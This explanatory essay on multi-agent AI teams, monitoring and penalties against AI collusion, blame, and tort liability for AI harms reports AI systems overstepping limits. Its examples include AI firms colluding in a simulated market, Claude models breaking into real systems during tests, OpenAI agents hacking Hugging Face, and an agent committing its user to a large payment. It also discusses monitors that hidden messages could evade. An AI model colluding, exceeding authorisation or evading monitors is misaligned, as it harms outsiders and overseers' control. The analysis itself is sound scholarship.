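At a simulated clinic with a full calendar, agents had to fit in urgent patients by moving routine appointments. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, separate Opus 5 agents succeeded 70% of the time and a coordinator 85%. In 80% of the cases the agents missed, at least one agent had all the facts by the end, but no agent made the booking in time.

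Letting the agents message each other didn't solve this. Across all the clinic scenarios, Opus 5 agents succeeded more often without messaging (81%) than with it (70%), perhaps because they could all read the same patient notes. Clearer instructions helped. Success rose from 71% to 95% when the researchers told the agents to book urgent patients the same day, finish the booking before ending the call and act on facts from other callers. The coordinator achieved 84% without these instructions.

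Teams can't always have a single coordinator, because people may not want to share their plans or accept someone else's priorities. Teams may also change as developers gain experience with them. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicts that setups based mainly on prompts won't last. Training could teach agents to take responsibility for the whole task, but training that rewarded only the team's output might also make them better at pursuing a flawed goal together.

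### Dividing information and dividing tasks

Waites's team suggests that separate roles make agents more reliable, but the sepsis teams became less safe when they divided their work. This may be because they divided it differently. Waites's fact-checker and critic each judge the whole document using different information, and a draft has to satisfy both. In the sepsis team, each coder handles an eighth of the program, so all eight parts can do what the manager asked while the program as a whole still misses half the patients.

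The watchmaker in Simon's example could divide his work because a watch is made of units that he could test separately. A fact-checker can likewise compare each claim with its source. But whether a program treats enough patients depends on how its parts work together, so somebody has to test the whole program. Even that may not be enough if the tester can't change the parts. The reviewers told to consider the whole system could only approve one coder's work or send it back, while the safety lead could change any part.

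This explanation fits the results, but the evidence that dividing information helps is much weaker than the evidence that dividing tasks can hurt. A better test would give the same tasks to a single agent, to a team whose checkers each see all the information, and to a team whose checkers each see different information. People who did not know which system wrote each document would then judge the documents. Waites lists experiments that vary the team's structure as the next step.

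### Rules with penalties

Giving one agent responsibility for the whole is harder when agents belong to competing companies, which may gain from working together at their customers' expense. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) propose governing such agents as institutions govern people, with public rules, monitoring, rewards and penalties. They argue that an agent may ignore its training and written instructions when its goal gives it a reason to.

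Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested the proposal in a companion paper, also called *Institutional AI*. Two AI-run firms sold the same two products and decided in each round how much of each to make. If each firm leaves one product mostly to the other, both can charge more. The researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three conditions:

| Condition | Runs with severe collusion |
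|---|---|
| No rules | 50% |
| Written ban on collusion | 44% |
| Monitoring and penalties | 5.6% |

The written ban had no reliable effect, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more with the ban than without it. In the third condition, an ordinary computer program checked for signs that the firms were dividing the market. It issued a warning first, then fines that rose from 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and finally a temporary suspension. Firms could return to good standing by changing their behaviour.

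Penalties should deter a firm that cares only about profit if:

chance of a penalty × size of the penalty ≥ extra profit from colluding

If collusion earns a firm an extra $300 per round and the monitor catches it half the time, the penalty must be at least $600 to remove the incentive to collude. The penalty can be smaller if the monitor catches collusion more often.

The fall in collusion is impressive, but the threat of penalties rarely prevented violations altogether. The monitor took action in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines. Each round it also told the firms their status and how to recover, so some of the improvement may have come from clearer and more frequent instructions. Repeating the experiment with the same notices but no fines would help separate the effect of the fines from that of the instructions.

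The monitor also looked for the same patterns that the researchers used to measure collusion, so firms might have learned to avoid those patterns while still keeping prices high. Profits fell by 16%, which suggests more competition, but the fines could account for part of the fall. The market was also very simple, with two firms that couldn't talk to each other. Real agents might use hidden messages that a monitor would miss.

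Fines worked here because the agents' goal was profit. They would have little effect on an agent whose goal doesn't depend on money, and they wouldn't have helped the sepsis teams much, since the coders were doing what the manager had asked. Penalties can also draw effort away from things that are hard to measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who argued that paying teachers a fixed salary may be better than rewarding them for test scores, because such rewards encourage them to neglect creative problem-solving. An agent that pays a fine for every late delivery may similarly neglect safety.

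Penalties therefore seem most useful where agents have clear incentives to break a rule and a monitor can reliably detect violations. The monitor may have to be automatic, because human oversight may be too slow. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) points out that existing institutions assume oversight at human speed is enough. But an automatic monitor can punish the wrong firm or miss a new kind of collusion, so the people who run it need the authority to reverse its decisions and change its rules.

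## When people, organisations and AI systems can be held responsible

A fine can change how a firm behaves even if nobody there deserves blame. Being responsible for a harm here means deserving blame for it, being liable means having to pay for it, and being accountable means having to explain it. In the earlier car dealership example, a language-model agent listed a damaged car as accident-free, and a busy manager approved the listing after a glance. The dealership may well have to compensate the customer, but that doesn't settle who deserves blame.

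### Control, knowledge and reasons

Philosophers usually set three conditions for blaming someone. She must have had control over what she did, she must have known the relevant facts or been able to find them out, and she must be able to respond to reasons, which means recognising a good reason to act differently and acting on it. We don't blame a toddler for breaking a vase, because he can't yet respond to reasons this way.

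Bounded rationality weakens all three. The manager could have stopped this listing, but he couldn't have studied the other forty as well. He didn't know about the damage. On a quiet day he might have noticed a warning sign and acted on it, but he was in a hurry.

These limits don't automatically excuse him. We excuse people for what they could not have foreseen, but not for careless ignorance. If a repair bill was in a file he could have opened in a minute, he was careless. If the previous owner had hidden the damage and no record mentioned it, he has a good excuse. The case is harder when a check takes an hour per car, which may be too much to expect for finding a scratched door but not for finding faulty brakes.

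Sometimes the blame lies with whoever made an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car when it crashes, but he chose to drink before driving. Similarly, the manager may have had no time because the dealership's owner dismissed two colleagues after buying the AI system. In that case, the owner deserves some of the blame, even though she never saw the listing.

The philosopher Gideon Rosen argued in 2004 that tracing blame back like this rarely reaches anyone who is clearly guilty. Suppose the manager failed to open the file because he didn't realise he should. We then have to explain that ignorance too, and keep going back until we find a moment when he knowingly did wrong. Such moments may be rare and hard to identify. One reply is that ignorance can show how little someone cares. A manager who never misses an error that would cost him money, but often misses errors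 that cost his customers money, can be blamed even if he never decided to be careless. A single mistake by a busy person is much weaker evidence of not caring.

### Machines that learn

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) asked what happens to these conditions when a machine learns. With an ordinary machine, the operator is responsible as long as it works as the manual describes, because the manual lets her predict what it will do. If the machine is defective, the manufacturer is responsible. Some accidents are nobody's fault. For example, if a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars and it falls into a hole during a sandstorm, society bears the loss.

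One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that learns from the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. Nobody gave the system a wrong command. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the minimum, but can't predict any particular wait. Like any agent that learns by exploring, the system also has to make some mistakes. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control to be justly blamed, and calls this a responsibility gap. He thinks society must either stop using such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face the gap.

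Matthias's argument is stronger for a particular long wait than for the risk of long waits. In a footnote, he dismisses statistics such as "97% of lifts perform within 1% of their best" because they guarantee nothing about any one lift. But a manufacturer with that figure knows that 3% perform worse. Similarly, we blame a drug company for hiding the risk of a dangerous reaction, or for selling a drug that does more harm than good, even though it can't predict which patient will have the reaction. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for failing to advertise the dangers.

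In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) deny that responsibility gaps exist. In their view, the harm an autonomous machine causes is either blameless or indirectly the fault of people such as its designers, manufacturers or regulators, depending on whether those people kept the risk to an acceptable level.

This seems right for most language-model agents. Their weights usually stay fixed in use, so a developer can test the same model customers will get, which the maker of Matthias's lift could not do. The developer still can't test every situation the model will meet, but can estimate how often it goes wrong and decide what to let it do.

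### Many hands and the nearest operator

Indirect blame may have to be divided among hundreds of people. Suppose ten employees each make a small choice that raises the chance of a serious fault by one percentage point. Together they raise it by ten points, but each can truthfully say that their choice made little difference and that they didn't know about the other nine choices. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980. It concerns whom to blame afterwards, unlike diffusion of responsibility, which makes people less likely to act.

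Bovens describes four ways for a forum to hold an organisation or its members to account, each with a drawback. It can hold the organisation as a whole to account, which may hurt employees who did nothing wrong. It can hold only the person at the top to account, but that person may have known nothing. It can treat every member as answerable for everything, which ignores how much each contributed. Or it can judge each person by their own part, which is the fairest approach but requires evidence that outsiders seldom have.

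In practice, blame often falls on whoever was closest to the accident. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied well-known accidents involving automated systems and how the media covered them. A "moral crumple zone" is a human operator with limited control who absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

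One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots lost control of an aircraft they had rarely flown by hand at that height. The pilots made serious errors, but blaming only them overlooks the blocked sensors and an automated system that did most of the flying and handed over control when flying was hardest. A few famous accidents can show how this happens, but not how often.

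Similarly, the manager at the dealership looks like he is in control because he approves the listings, but other people decided how many he had to check and what information he saw. A human reviewer without enough time or authority adds little safety, but the company can still blame that person for mistakes.

### Could the AI system itself be responsible?

List (2021) compares AI systems with group agents such as corporations. He argues that either kind of agent is fit to be held responsible if it can make judgements about right and wrong and act on them, has access to the relevant information, and controls what it does. These conditions are close to those for people, and none explicitly requires a human body or feelings. List thinks an AI system could in principle meet them.

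According to *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, a reply to List's paper, he also proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its designers have made it moral or someone has agreed in advance to take on its liability. For example, a hospital could use an autonomous diagnostic system if the manufacturer had agreed to pay for the harm the system caused.

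The reply objects that requiring moral AI is too demanding, because it is technically difficult to build and there are other ways to check a system's quality. A program that reads X-rays may be safe even if it can't make moral judgements. The reply also argues that liability agreements work only by applying rules about group responsibility that we already have good reason to accept, so AI needs no special rules.

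The agreements still seem useful, because victims know whom to approach and whoever signs has a reason to check the system. But they can't transfer blame. A company that pays for an accident it could not have prevented is no more to blame than an insurer that pays for a house fire.

### Objections to the comparison with corporations

Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, think it is a mistake to compare AI systems with corporations. A corporation consists of people and can act only through them, whereas an AI system acts by itself once it is running. Punishing a corporation can push shareholders and managers to prevent the next offence, although it may also hurt innocent staff. Punishing an AI system has neither effect because the system contains no people, and they compare doing so to shooting arrows into the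 sky to punish the sky for a tornado.

They also imagine a racist programmer who builds a program for approving loans and later gives up his racist beliefs. The program continues to discriminate, but they argue that a racist organisation would change if all its members gave up such beliefs.

The second half of this contrast is too simple, because an organisation's routines can outlast the beliefs of the people who set them up. A bank with no racist employees may therefore keep using a lending rule that discriminates. The first half is also less clear now that AI agents often work inside firms where people set their tasks and approve their output. Punishing the dealership's agent would deter nobody, but making the dealership pay might lead it to hire another reviewer.

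Bhargava and Velasquez show that the usual reasons for punishing corporations don't apply to AI. They don't rule out that an AI system could meet List's conditions, and they leave open whether we can or should hold one responsible.

### Is a gap a problem?

Bhargava and Velasquez also argue that sometimes nobody is to blame for a terrible outcome, because a bad outcome doesn't create a fixed amount of responsibility that must go to somebody.

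The philosopher Peter Königs accepts that autonomous machines create responsibility gaps but argues that these need not be a problem. Champagne replies in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* that this makes no sense, because calling something a responsibility gap already implies that responsibility is missing where it ought to exist. This objection is mostly about wording, and Königs could answer it by replacing the word "gap".

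A more useful test is to ask what would go wrong if nobody were to blame. Insurance or a public fund could still compensate victims, and investigators could still find and fix the cause. The main danger is that people who never have to answer for a system will take less care over it. If a company keeps the profits from a risky agent while others bear the losses, it will probably take too many risks, whether or not philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Königs's argument is therefore stronger when somebody who can reduce the risk also has to pay for the harm.

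### The accountability theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, try to prove that a gap is sometimes unavoidable. They divide responsibility for each type of outcome into shares and set four requirements, or axioms:

- **Attributability.** Only those whose actions affected the outcome can have a share.
- **Foreseeability.** Nobody's share can be larger than the probability with which they could have predicted the outcome.
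- **Non-vacuity.** At least one share must be larger than some minimum.
- **Completeness.** The shares must add up to 1.

The theorem concerns feedback loops that include both people and AI systems. In one example, a diagnostic model informs a treatment model, which advises a doctor, whose decisions feed back into the diagnostic model. Each AI system gets an autonomy score, which multiplies the share of its actions that fall outside what its supervisor would approve by the share of its beliefs that the supervisor's own beliefs don't reveal. The diagnostic model scores 0.30 × 0.85, or 0.255, and the treatment model 0.25 × 0.70, or 0.175. The argument uses the lowest score in the loop, A, and the number of members, n:

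1. Some outcomes depend only on the members of the loop. By attributability, nobody else can have a share in them.
2. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that no member can predict such an outcome with a probability above 1 − A, because each would have to predict what an autonomous system will do. By foreseeability, no share can be larger than this.
3. All the shares together therefore come to at most n × (1 − A). If A is above 1 − 1/n, this is less than 1, which contradicts completeness.

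For a loop of three, the threshold for A is 0.667, and the medical example is far below it. In a financial trading example, A is 0.621, so the shares can total up to 1.137. If A rises to 0.70, they can total only 0.9, and a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. Audits alone can't fix this, and transparency helps only by making the AI systems more predictable, which lowers their autonomy scores.

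Tibebu and Shemtaga ran 3,000 simulated systems, which behaved as the theorem predicts. They point out that this tests only whether the model is consistent, not how well it describes real systems.

The axioms can conflict even when no AI is involved. Suppose a man loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, fires at someone and kills him. He could predict the death with a probability of only one in six, so foreseeability limits his share of the responsibility to a sixth. Nobody else was involved, so the other five-sixths falls on no one, yet most people would hold him fully responsible. The paper claims that a fair division always exists below the threshold, but its proof assumes that the members' chances of predicting the outcome add up to at least 1, which rules out cases like this one.

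The second step of the proof is also doubtful, because an outcome can be predictable even when the actions leading to it are not. For example, we can predict that a careless sales agent will mislead some customers this year without knowing which ones.

The threshold also depends on AI systems being able to take a share of responsibility. With one doctor, two AI systems and an autonomy score (A) of 0.6, the theorem allows responsibility to be fully divided, but the doctor's share can be at most 0.4, so the AI systems must take at least 0.6. If AI systems can't be responsible for anything, a full division in that loop is impossible at any autonomy score above zero.

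### What liability gives up

Societies already have ways of making someone pay for the whole of a harm, and each breaks at least one of the axioms:

| Arrangement | Who pays | Axiom it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | A party that contributed to the harm, whether or not it could have foreseen it | Foreseeability |
| Joint liability | Any contributor may have to pay for all of it | Foreseeability, and also completeness until the contributors divide the bill |
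| Insurance or an agreement to take on liability | Possibly someone who played no part | Attributability, and usually foreseeability |

Joint liability violates completeness because if three parties are each liable for the full amount, their shares add up to 3. Once they divide the bill, the shares add up to 1, but some may still exceed the limit set by foreseeability.

We can most easily give up the foreseeability axiom when deciding who should pay for harm, because a company that profits from an unpredictable system can set aside money for accidents without knowing which ones will happen. Foreseeability is harder to give up when deciding whom to blame, because it is unfair to blame people for what they could not have foreseen. In that case we can give up completeness instead, since Bhargava and Velasquez are right that some harm may be nobody's fault. The theorem is therefore a good reason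 to decide payment and blame separately, but only weak support for the claim that autonomous AI makes accountability impossible.

### Models that entered real systems during tests

In 2026, Anthropic found that several Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' computer systems during security tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three incidents. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth and published a closer study of the first three.

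Neither Anthropic nor the outside partner that built the tests knew about the open connection. By the standard for careless ignorance, this only partly excuses them. The July report lists precautions that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, such as checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs as the tests ran. Nobody could have predicted exactly what the models would do, but the danger of connecting a model to the internet after telling it to break into computers is fairly obvious. The case fits Hindriks and Veluwenkamp's view that the blame is indirect better than Matthias's responsibility gap.

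It is also a case of many hands, because Anthropic traces the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Blaming the engineer who last changed the settings would create a moral crumple zone, since people at both companies missed chances to catch the error. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is a sensible way to get the problem fixed, but it doesn't settle how much blame the other company deserves.

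The models' own part is harder to judge. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. In September, Anthropic concluded that they had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. Its researchers had rerun the models from points partway through the incidents, sometimes after changing the evidence in front of them. This is close to a direct test of whether an agent responds to reasons, and the three models behaved differently:

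- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.
- Claude Mythos 5 kept saying that it was in a simulation. Making it clearer that this was false hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- An internal research model stopped by itself once it decided that its target was real, but in most of the reruns it carried on.

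By List's conditions, these models had some ability to respond to moral reasons, but not a dependable one. Mythos 5 also had access to the relevant facts. Other copies, shown the same evidence piece by piece without the history of the task, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. We would call this wilful ignorance in a person, which is a poor excuse. It is less clear what to call it in a model, and Anthropic now says it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

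Blaming the model would achieve little, as Bhargava and Velasquez would expect, and it could do harm if it drew attention away from the people who left the connection open. Correcting the model is more useful. In a simulated version of one test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. The July explanation, which gave the misconfiguration as the main cause, understated a fault in the models that also needed fixing.

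Tibebu and Shemtaga's theorem doesn't apply here because the models worked for between 10 and 34 hours at a time without any person taking part, so there was no loop of people and AI. They consider systems without such a loop governable, however autonomous the AI is. If an engineer had been watching and correcting the models, there would have been a loop and the theorem might have applied, but the harm would have been less likely. Whether there is a loop is therefore a poor guide to where accountability is most at risk.

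Anthropic has agreed to let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigate all four incidents, with wide access to transcripts and staff. This meets part of Bovens's definition of accountability, since METR can ask questions and reach its own judgement. Any penalties would have to come from others, such as customers, regulators or courts.

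## Legal liability for harm done by AI agents

Courts have long decided when people with limited time and knowledge must pay for the harm they cause. They mostly use tort law, the part of civil law that lets injured people claim compensation. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* argues that tort law will largely govern the most advanced AI until lawmakers regulate its development more firmly.

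### The reasonable person

The most common claim in tort law is negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. According to the legal publication Lawfare, the usual test is what a reasonably prudent person would have done, and a jury normally decides whether the defendant met that standard. Lawmakers can also settle the question in advance. For example, breaking a traffic safety law can count as proof of carelessness.

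The reasonable person is boundedly rational, since she knows only what someone in the defendant's position could have known and has no more time than the defendant had. But courts don't usually lower the standard for an adult with worse judgement than most. In the English case of *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), a man stacked hay near his neighbour's cottages and ignored warnings that it might catch fire. The hay caught fire and the cottages burned down. He argued that he had followed his own best judgement, but the court held him to the standard of an ordinary prudent person.

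Professionals can take shortcuts too, within limits. A lawyer can't read every case, but can check that the ones cited in a brief exist. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes *Mata v Avianca*, in which lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up, and kept defending it after others questioned whether the cases were real. The court found that they had abandoned their duty to check what they filed.

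### The Hand formula

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner of a barge that broke loose in New York harbour should have kept someone on board. He reasoned that failing to take a precaution is careless if:

B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose a firm can spend $1,000 to remove a 0.1% risk of a $2 million loss. The expected loss is $2,000, so the firm is required to take the precaution. If the same $1,000 removed only a quarter of the risk, it would reduce the expected loss by $500, and the firm would not be required to spend it.

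Resource rationality involves a similar comparison between effort and error, but the woman guessing the size of a concert audience weighed her effort against her own losses. Hand's formula also includes losses to other people.

Comparing the cost of a check with the harm it would prevent can explain why a manager at a car dealership might owe buyers a brake test but not a search for scratches. Suppose each check takes an hour of his time, which costs $50. If 2% of cars have a hidden scratch that would cost the buyer $300, looking for scratches saves $6 per car on average. If one car in 1,000 has faulty brakes that would cause $1 million of harm, testing the brakes saves $1,000 per car on average.

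Juries rarely do such calculations, and the probabilities may be unknown for a new technology. The comparison still suggests that companies should take more care with agents that act on a large scale. A $1,000 safeguard costs one cent per message if the agent sends 100,000 messages. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that no responsible director could approve an agent that might exceed its instructions unless there is some way to limit and withdraw its authority.

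### How employers answer for their staff

An employer may have to pay for harm an employee carelessly causes at work, such as a delivery driver hitting a cyclist on his round, even if it took every reasonable precaution in choosing and training him. The employer is liable because it profits from the deliveries, can supervise the driver and is more likely to be able to pay. It is normally not liable if the driver has gone off on business of his own, which lawyers call a frolic. Firms are also usually not liable for the mistakes of independent contractors whose methods they don't control.

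Yao applies these rules to AI agents. In one case, reported by the *New York Times* in March 2026, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, or about $31,000. He said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

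Heyneman had authorised the agent to contact people but not to commit him to a large payment. Yao proposes that courts use the log of such an exchange to find where an agent left the task its user had authorised. Yao compares an agent that drifts from its task without checking with the user to an employee on a frolic, and suggests that the agent's developer may then be liable for a defective product.

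The comparison with employees is imperfect. A victim can sue an employee who was acting for their own purposes, but an AI agent has no money, so excusing the user leaves the victim with nothing unless the developer pays. An agent that oversteps is also often still pursuing the user's goal, and employers are often liable for staff who do their job in a forbidden way. A user might therefore remain liable to outsiders for harm done by an agent that overstepped while pursuing the user's goal.

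### What is reasonable for a machine?

An employer is usually liable only if the employee was careless, so applying employer liability to an AI agent requires a standard of care for machines. In *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, Rane (2024) suggests that the human standard can guide AI in areas where people have set the norms. Diamantis (2025) considers that too lenient in *Reasonable AI*, because AI can and should outperform people at many tasks. Comparing an AI only with other AIs is often impossible because there are too few of them.

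Diamantis would instead pool people and AIs that do the same thing. An AI would be negligent if it caused injury more often than the pool as a whole. Suppose people have 2 accidents per million miles and existing AI drivers have 1. The standard then tightens as AIs do more of the driving:

| Miles driven by people | Miles driven by AIs | Pooled accidents per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 990 million | 10 million | 1.99 |
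| 500 million | 500 million | 1.50 |
| 100 million | 900 million | 1.10 |

A new AI with 1.6 accidents per million miles would pass in the first row and fail in the other two. The rule does not need rewriting as the technology improves, and it provides a baseline even when only one AI is on the road.

Diamantis also expects the standard to encourage firms to release every algorithm that makes people safer overall, and no others. This is only roughly right, because the effect on safety depends on which drivers the new AI replaces. In the second row, an AI with 1.6 accidents per million miles would count as negligent, even though it would prevent accidents if it replaced only human drivers. An AI with 1.4 would pass even if it increased accidents by replacing only safer AIs. Once AIs do all the driving, any AI that is less safe than average will fail, however safe it is.

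Chance can also mislead a court when an AI has driven few miles. An AI that averages one accident per million miles has a 26% chance of at least two in its first million, which would make it look worse than even the pool in the first row. Even with a long record, an AI with a low overall accident rate passes if its maker could have prevented a particular accident with a $10 repair. Under the Hand formula, the maker would have had a duty to make that repair.

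For driving, we can at least count miles and accidents. The pool is harder to define for an agent that writes car advertisements, because nobody records how often human copywriters make false claims. The standard therefore seems most useful for common activities with well-recorded accidents, and least useful for the rare and strange acts that make people worry about AI agents.

### Unpredictable acts and foreseeable harm

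Courts also limit liability for negligence to harm that a reasonable person could have foreseen, so the responsibility gap that philosophers describe can also arise in law. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, imagines an agent that schedules operations for a hospital. It wrongly gives a heart patient low priority, and the patient dies. The developer can argue that nobody could have predicted this error. The family can reply that delaying urgent treatment is an obvious danger of letting an agent schedule operations.

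Existing law gives the family some support, because foreseeability generally concerns the kind of harm rather than exactly how it happened. Blycha and colleagues cite *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), in which workers left paraffin lamps around an open manhole. Two boys went exploring with a lamp and it fell into the hole, causing an explosion that badly burned one of them. Britain's highest court ruled that burns were foreseeable even though the explosion wasn't.

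Whether a harm counts as foreseeable depends on how broadly a court describes it. Injury to somebody is always foreseeable, but an agent misplacing a particular patient on a particular day never is. US courts may consider foreseeability when deciding whether the defendant owed the victim a duty of care, whether the defendant was careless, and whether the carelessness was closely enough connected to the injury.

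Abungu wants courts to accept at the first stage that autonomous agents may injure people through misalignment, malfunction or misuse. Courts would still examine the details at the other two stages, so a developer that took reasonable care would not have to pay. This modest change would mainly stop claims from failing before a court looks at what the developer did.

Abungu justifies the proposal by arguing that AI systems are opaque because developers chose performance over interpretability. This overstates how much choice developers have, since none yet knows how to make a leading model fully understandable. But developers do choose whether to release a model they can't fully predict and how much to let it do, and that is enough to support the proposal.

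Yao points out that a broad view of foreseeability can establish a duty of care without showing how to divide the fault between the user and the developer. What counts as foreseeable also changes over time. Blycha and colleagues argue that, because of published incidents, companies ought already to know that agents may exceed their instructions. The first company whose agent causes an entirely new kind of harm may have an excuse that later companies won't have.

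### Which AI did it?

A court has to know whose agent acted before it can ask what was foreseeable. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a man who lets an AI assistant improve his home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of cheap open-source agents. Three months later, the FBI tells the man that his network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. The open-source agents no longer exist, the other services deny responsibility, and nobody recognises the agent that approved the connection.

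Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification. Thin identification connects an AI's action to a person or company that can answer for it. Thick identification picks out a lasting AI agent with stable goals, so that a penalty affects the agent that misbehaved. Thick identification is much harder because agents can copy themselves, merge and disappear. Arbel and colleagues consider it necessary because people will increasingly be unable to supervise everything their agents do.

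One proposed solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a registered company that people own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts and face lawsuits in its own name. Each of its official acts would carry a secure digital certificate, which its AI manager could use to give limited powers to other agents. Courts could then trace those acts to the owners, who might have to pay if they could reasonably have prevented the harm.

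Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to emerge from competition. Agents need money and computing power for almost any goal, so an A-corp's managers would have reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals. A-corps whose managers chose badly would run out of resources. Fines would then matter to the remaining A-corps, much as they did to the profit-seeking firms in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' simulated market.

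Thin identification seems worth pursuing even if this prediction is wrong. The certificate makes it easy to trace a contract or a payment, but an agent breaking into a computer has no reason to show it. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption won't be enough. Also, if an A-corp owns $10,000 and causes $1 million of damage, its victims will recover little unless the owners were also at fault or the law requires insurance.

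### Should developers pay without being at fault?

The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, has written a model state law that would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Victims wouldn't have to prove negligence, a defect or the absence of human control.

One argument for the law is that victims can't see the evidence. In a summary of the bill, the Future of Life Institute (2026) points out that a few companies make all the design, training and safety decisions internally. It adds that developers use contracts to pass liability to smaller firms, which can do little to test or repair the model.

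Strict liability also affects whether a company releases a risky product at all. Suppose a developer would earn $3 million from an agent that is expected to cause $5 million of harm to outsiders, even with every worthwhile precaution. Under a negligence rule, a developer that takes those precautions owes nothing for the harm, so it releases the agent. Under strict liability, it would expect to lose $2 million, so it does not release it.

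Diamantis objects that strict liability goes too far because it slows innovation and puts domestic firms at a disadvantage against foreign competitors. A commentary from the Institute for Law and AI replies that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. But developers don't receive all the benefits of their agents. If the agent in the example were worth $20 million to its users on top of what they paid, releasing it would do more good than harm, but strict liability could still prevent its release unless the developer could raise the price.

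Liability may also be too weak a deterrent for the largest disasters. A company worth $10 billion can't pay for $1 trillion of damage, so once the damage exceeds what it can pay, a worse disaster costs it nothing more. Requiring insurance would help if insurers are willing to sell it. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability without practical ways to manage and insure the risk could deter people from using agents at all.

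The case for strict liability is strongest when an agent harms people who never chose to use it and the developer holds the evidence. It is weaker when a user picks the task, sets the permissions and ignores obvious warnings, because a user who never bears the loss has little reason to be careful. Strict liability still requires proof of which AI caused the harm.

### What courts have decided

Judging by the rulings so far, companies are unlikely to escape liability by blaming their software. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and awarded Moffatt about 800 Canadian dollars, finding that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make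 the chatbot accurate. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning would apply easily to the dealership's false advertisement.

Two US rulings have let claims against AI companies proceed without deciding who should win. In *Mobley v Workday* (July 2024), a federal court in California allowed a claim that a company selling software to screen job applicants had acted as the employers' agent, which could make the company liable as well as the employers. In *Garcia v Character Technologies* (May 2025), a Florida court allowed product liability claims over a chatbot that a teenager had used before his suicide. Abungu sees the case as a sign that courts are increasingly willing to treat AI systems as products. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court never decided whether the product was defective.

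According to Yao, a California statute called AB 316 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on the system's autonomy as a complete defence. Defendants can still argue that they took reasonable care.

California is suing OpenAI over a July 2026 incident in which agents the company was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI tools and data. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that about 700 agents took part over two and a half days. The complaint also states that OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during tests.

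California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the incident "entirely foreseeable", as Lecher (2026) reports in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*. But the state, which filed the case on 16 November, is suing for unfair business practices and public nuisance, not negligence. It wants the court to order changes, impose penalties of $2,500 per violation and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

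*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the lawsuit singles the company out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI has since strengthened its safeguards. Pointing to other laboratories would be a weak defence to negligence, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Judge Learned Hand gave that reason in 1932 when he held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, even though most tugs had none.

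### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on sale or into service after 9 December 2026. It covers software and AI systems, including those supplied over the internet (Legal 500, *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”*, 2026). A victim has to prove that a defect caused damage, but not that anyone was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. This addresses much of the Future of Life Institute's complaint about hidden evidence.

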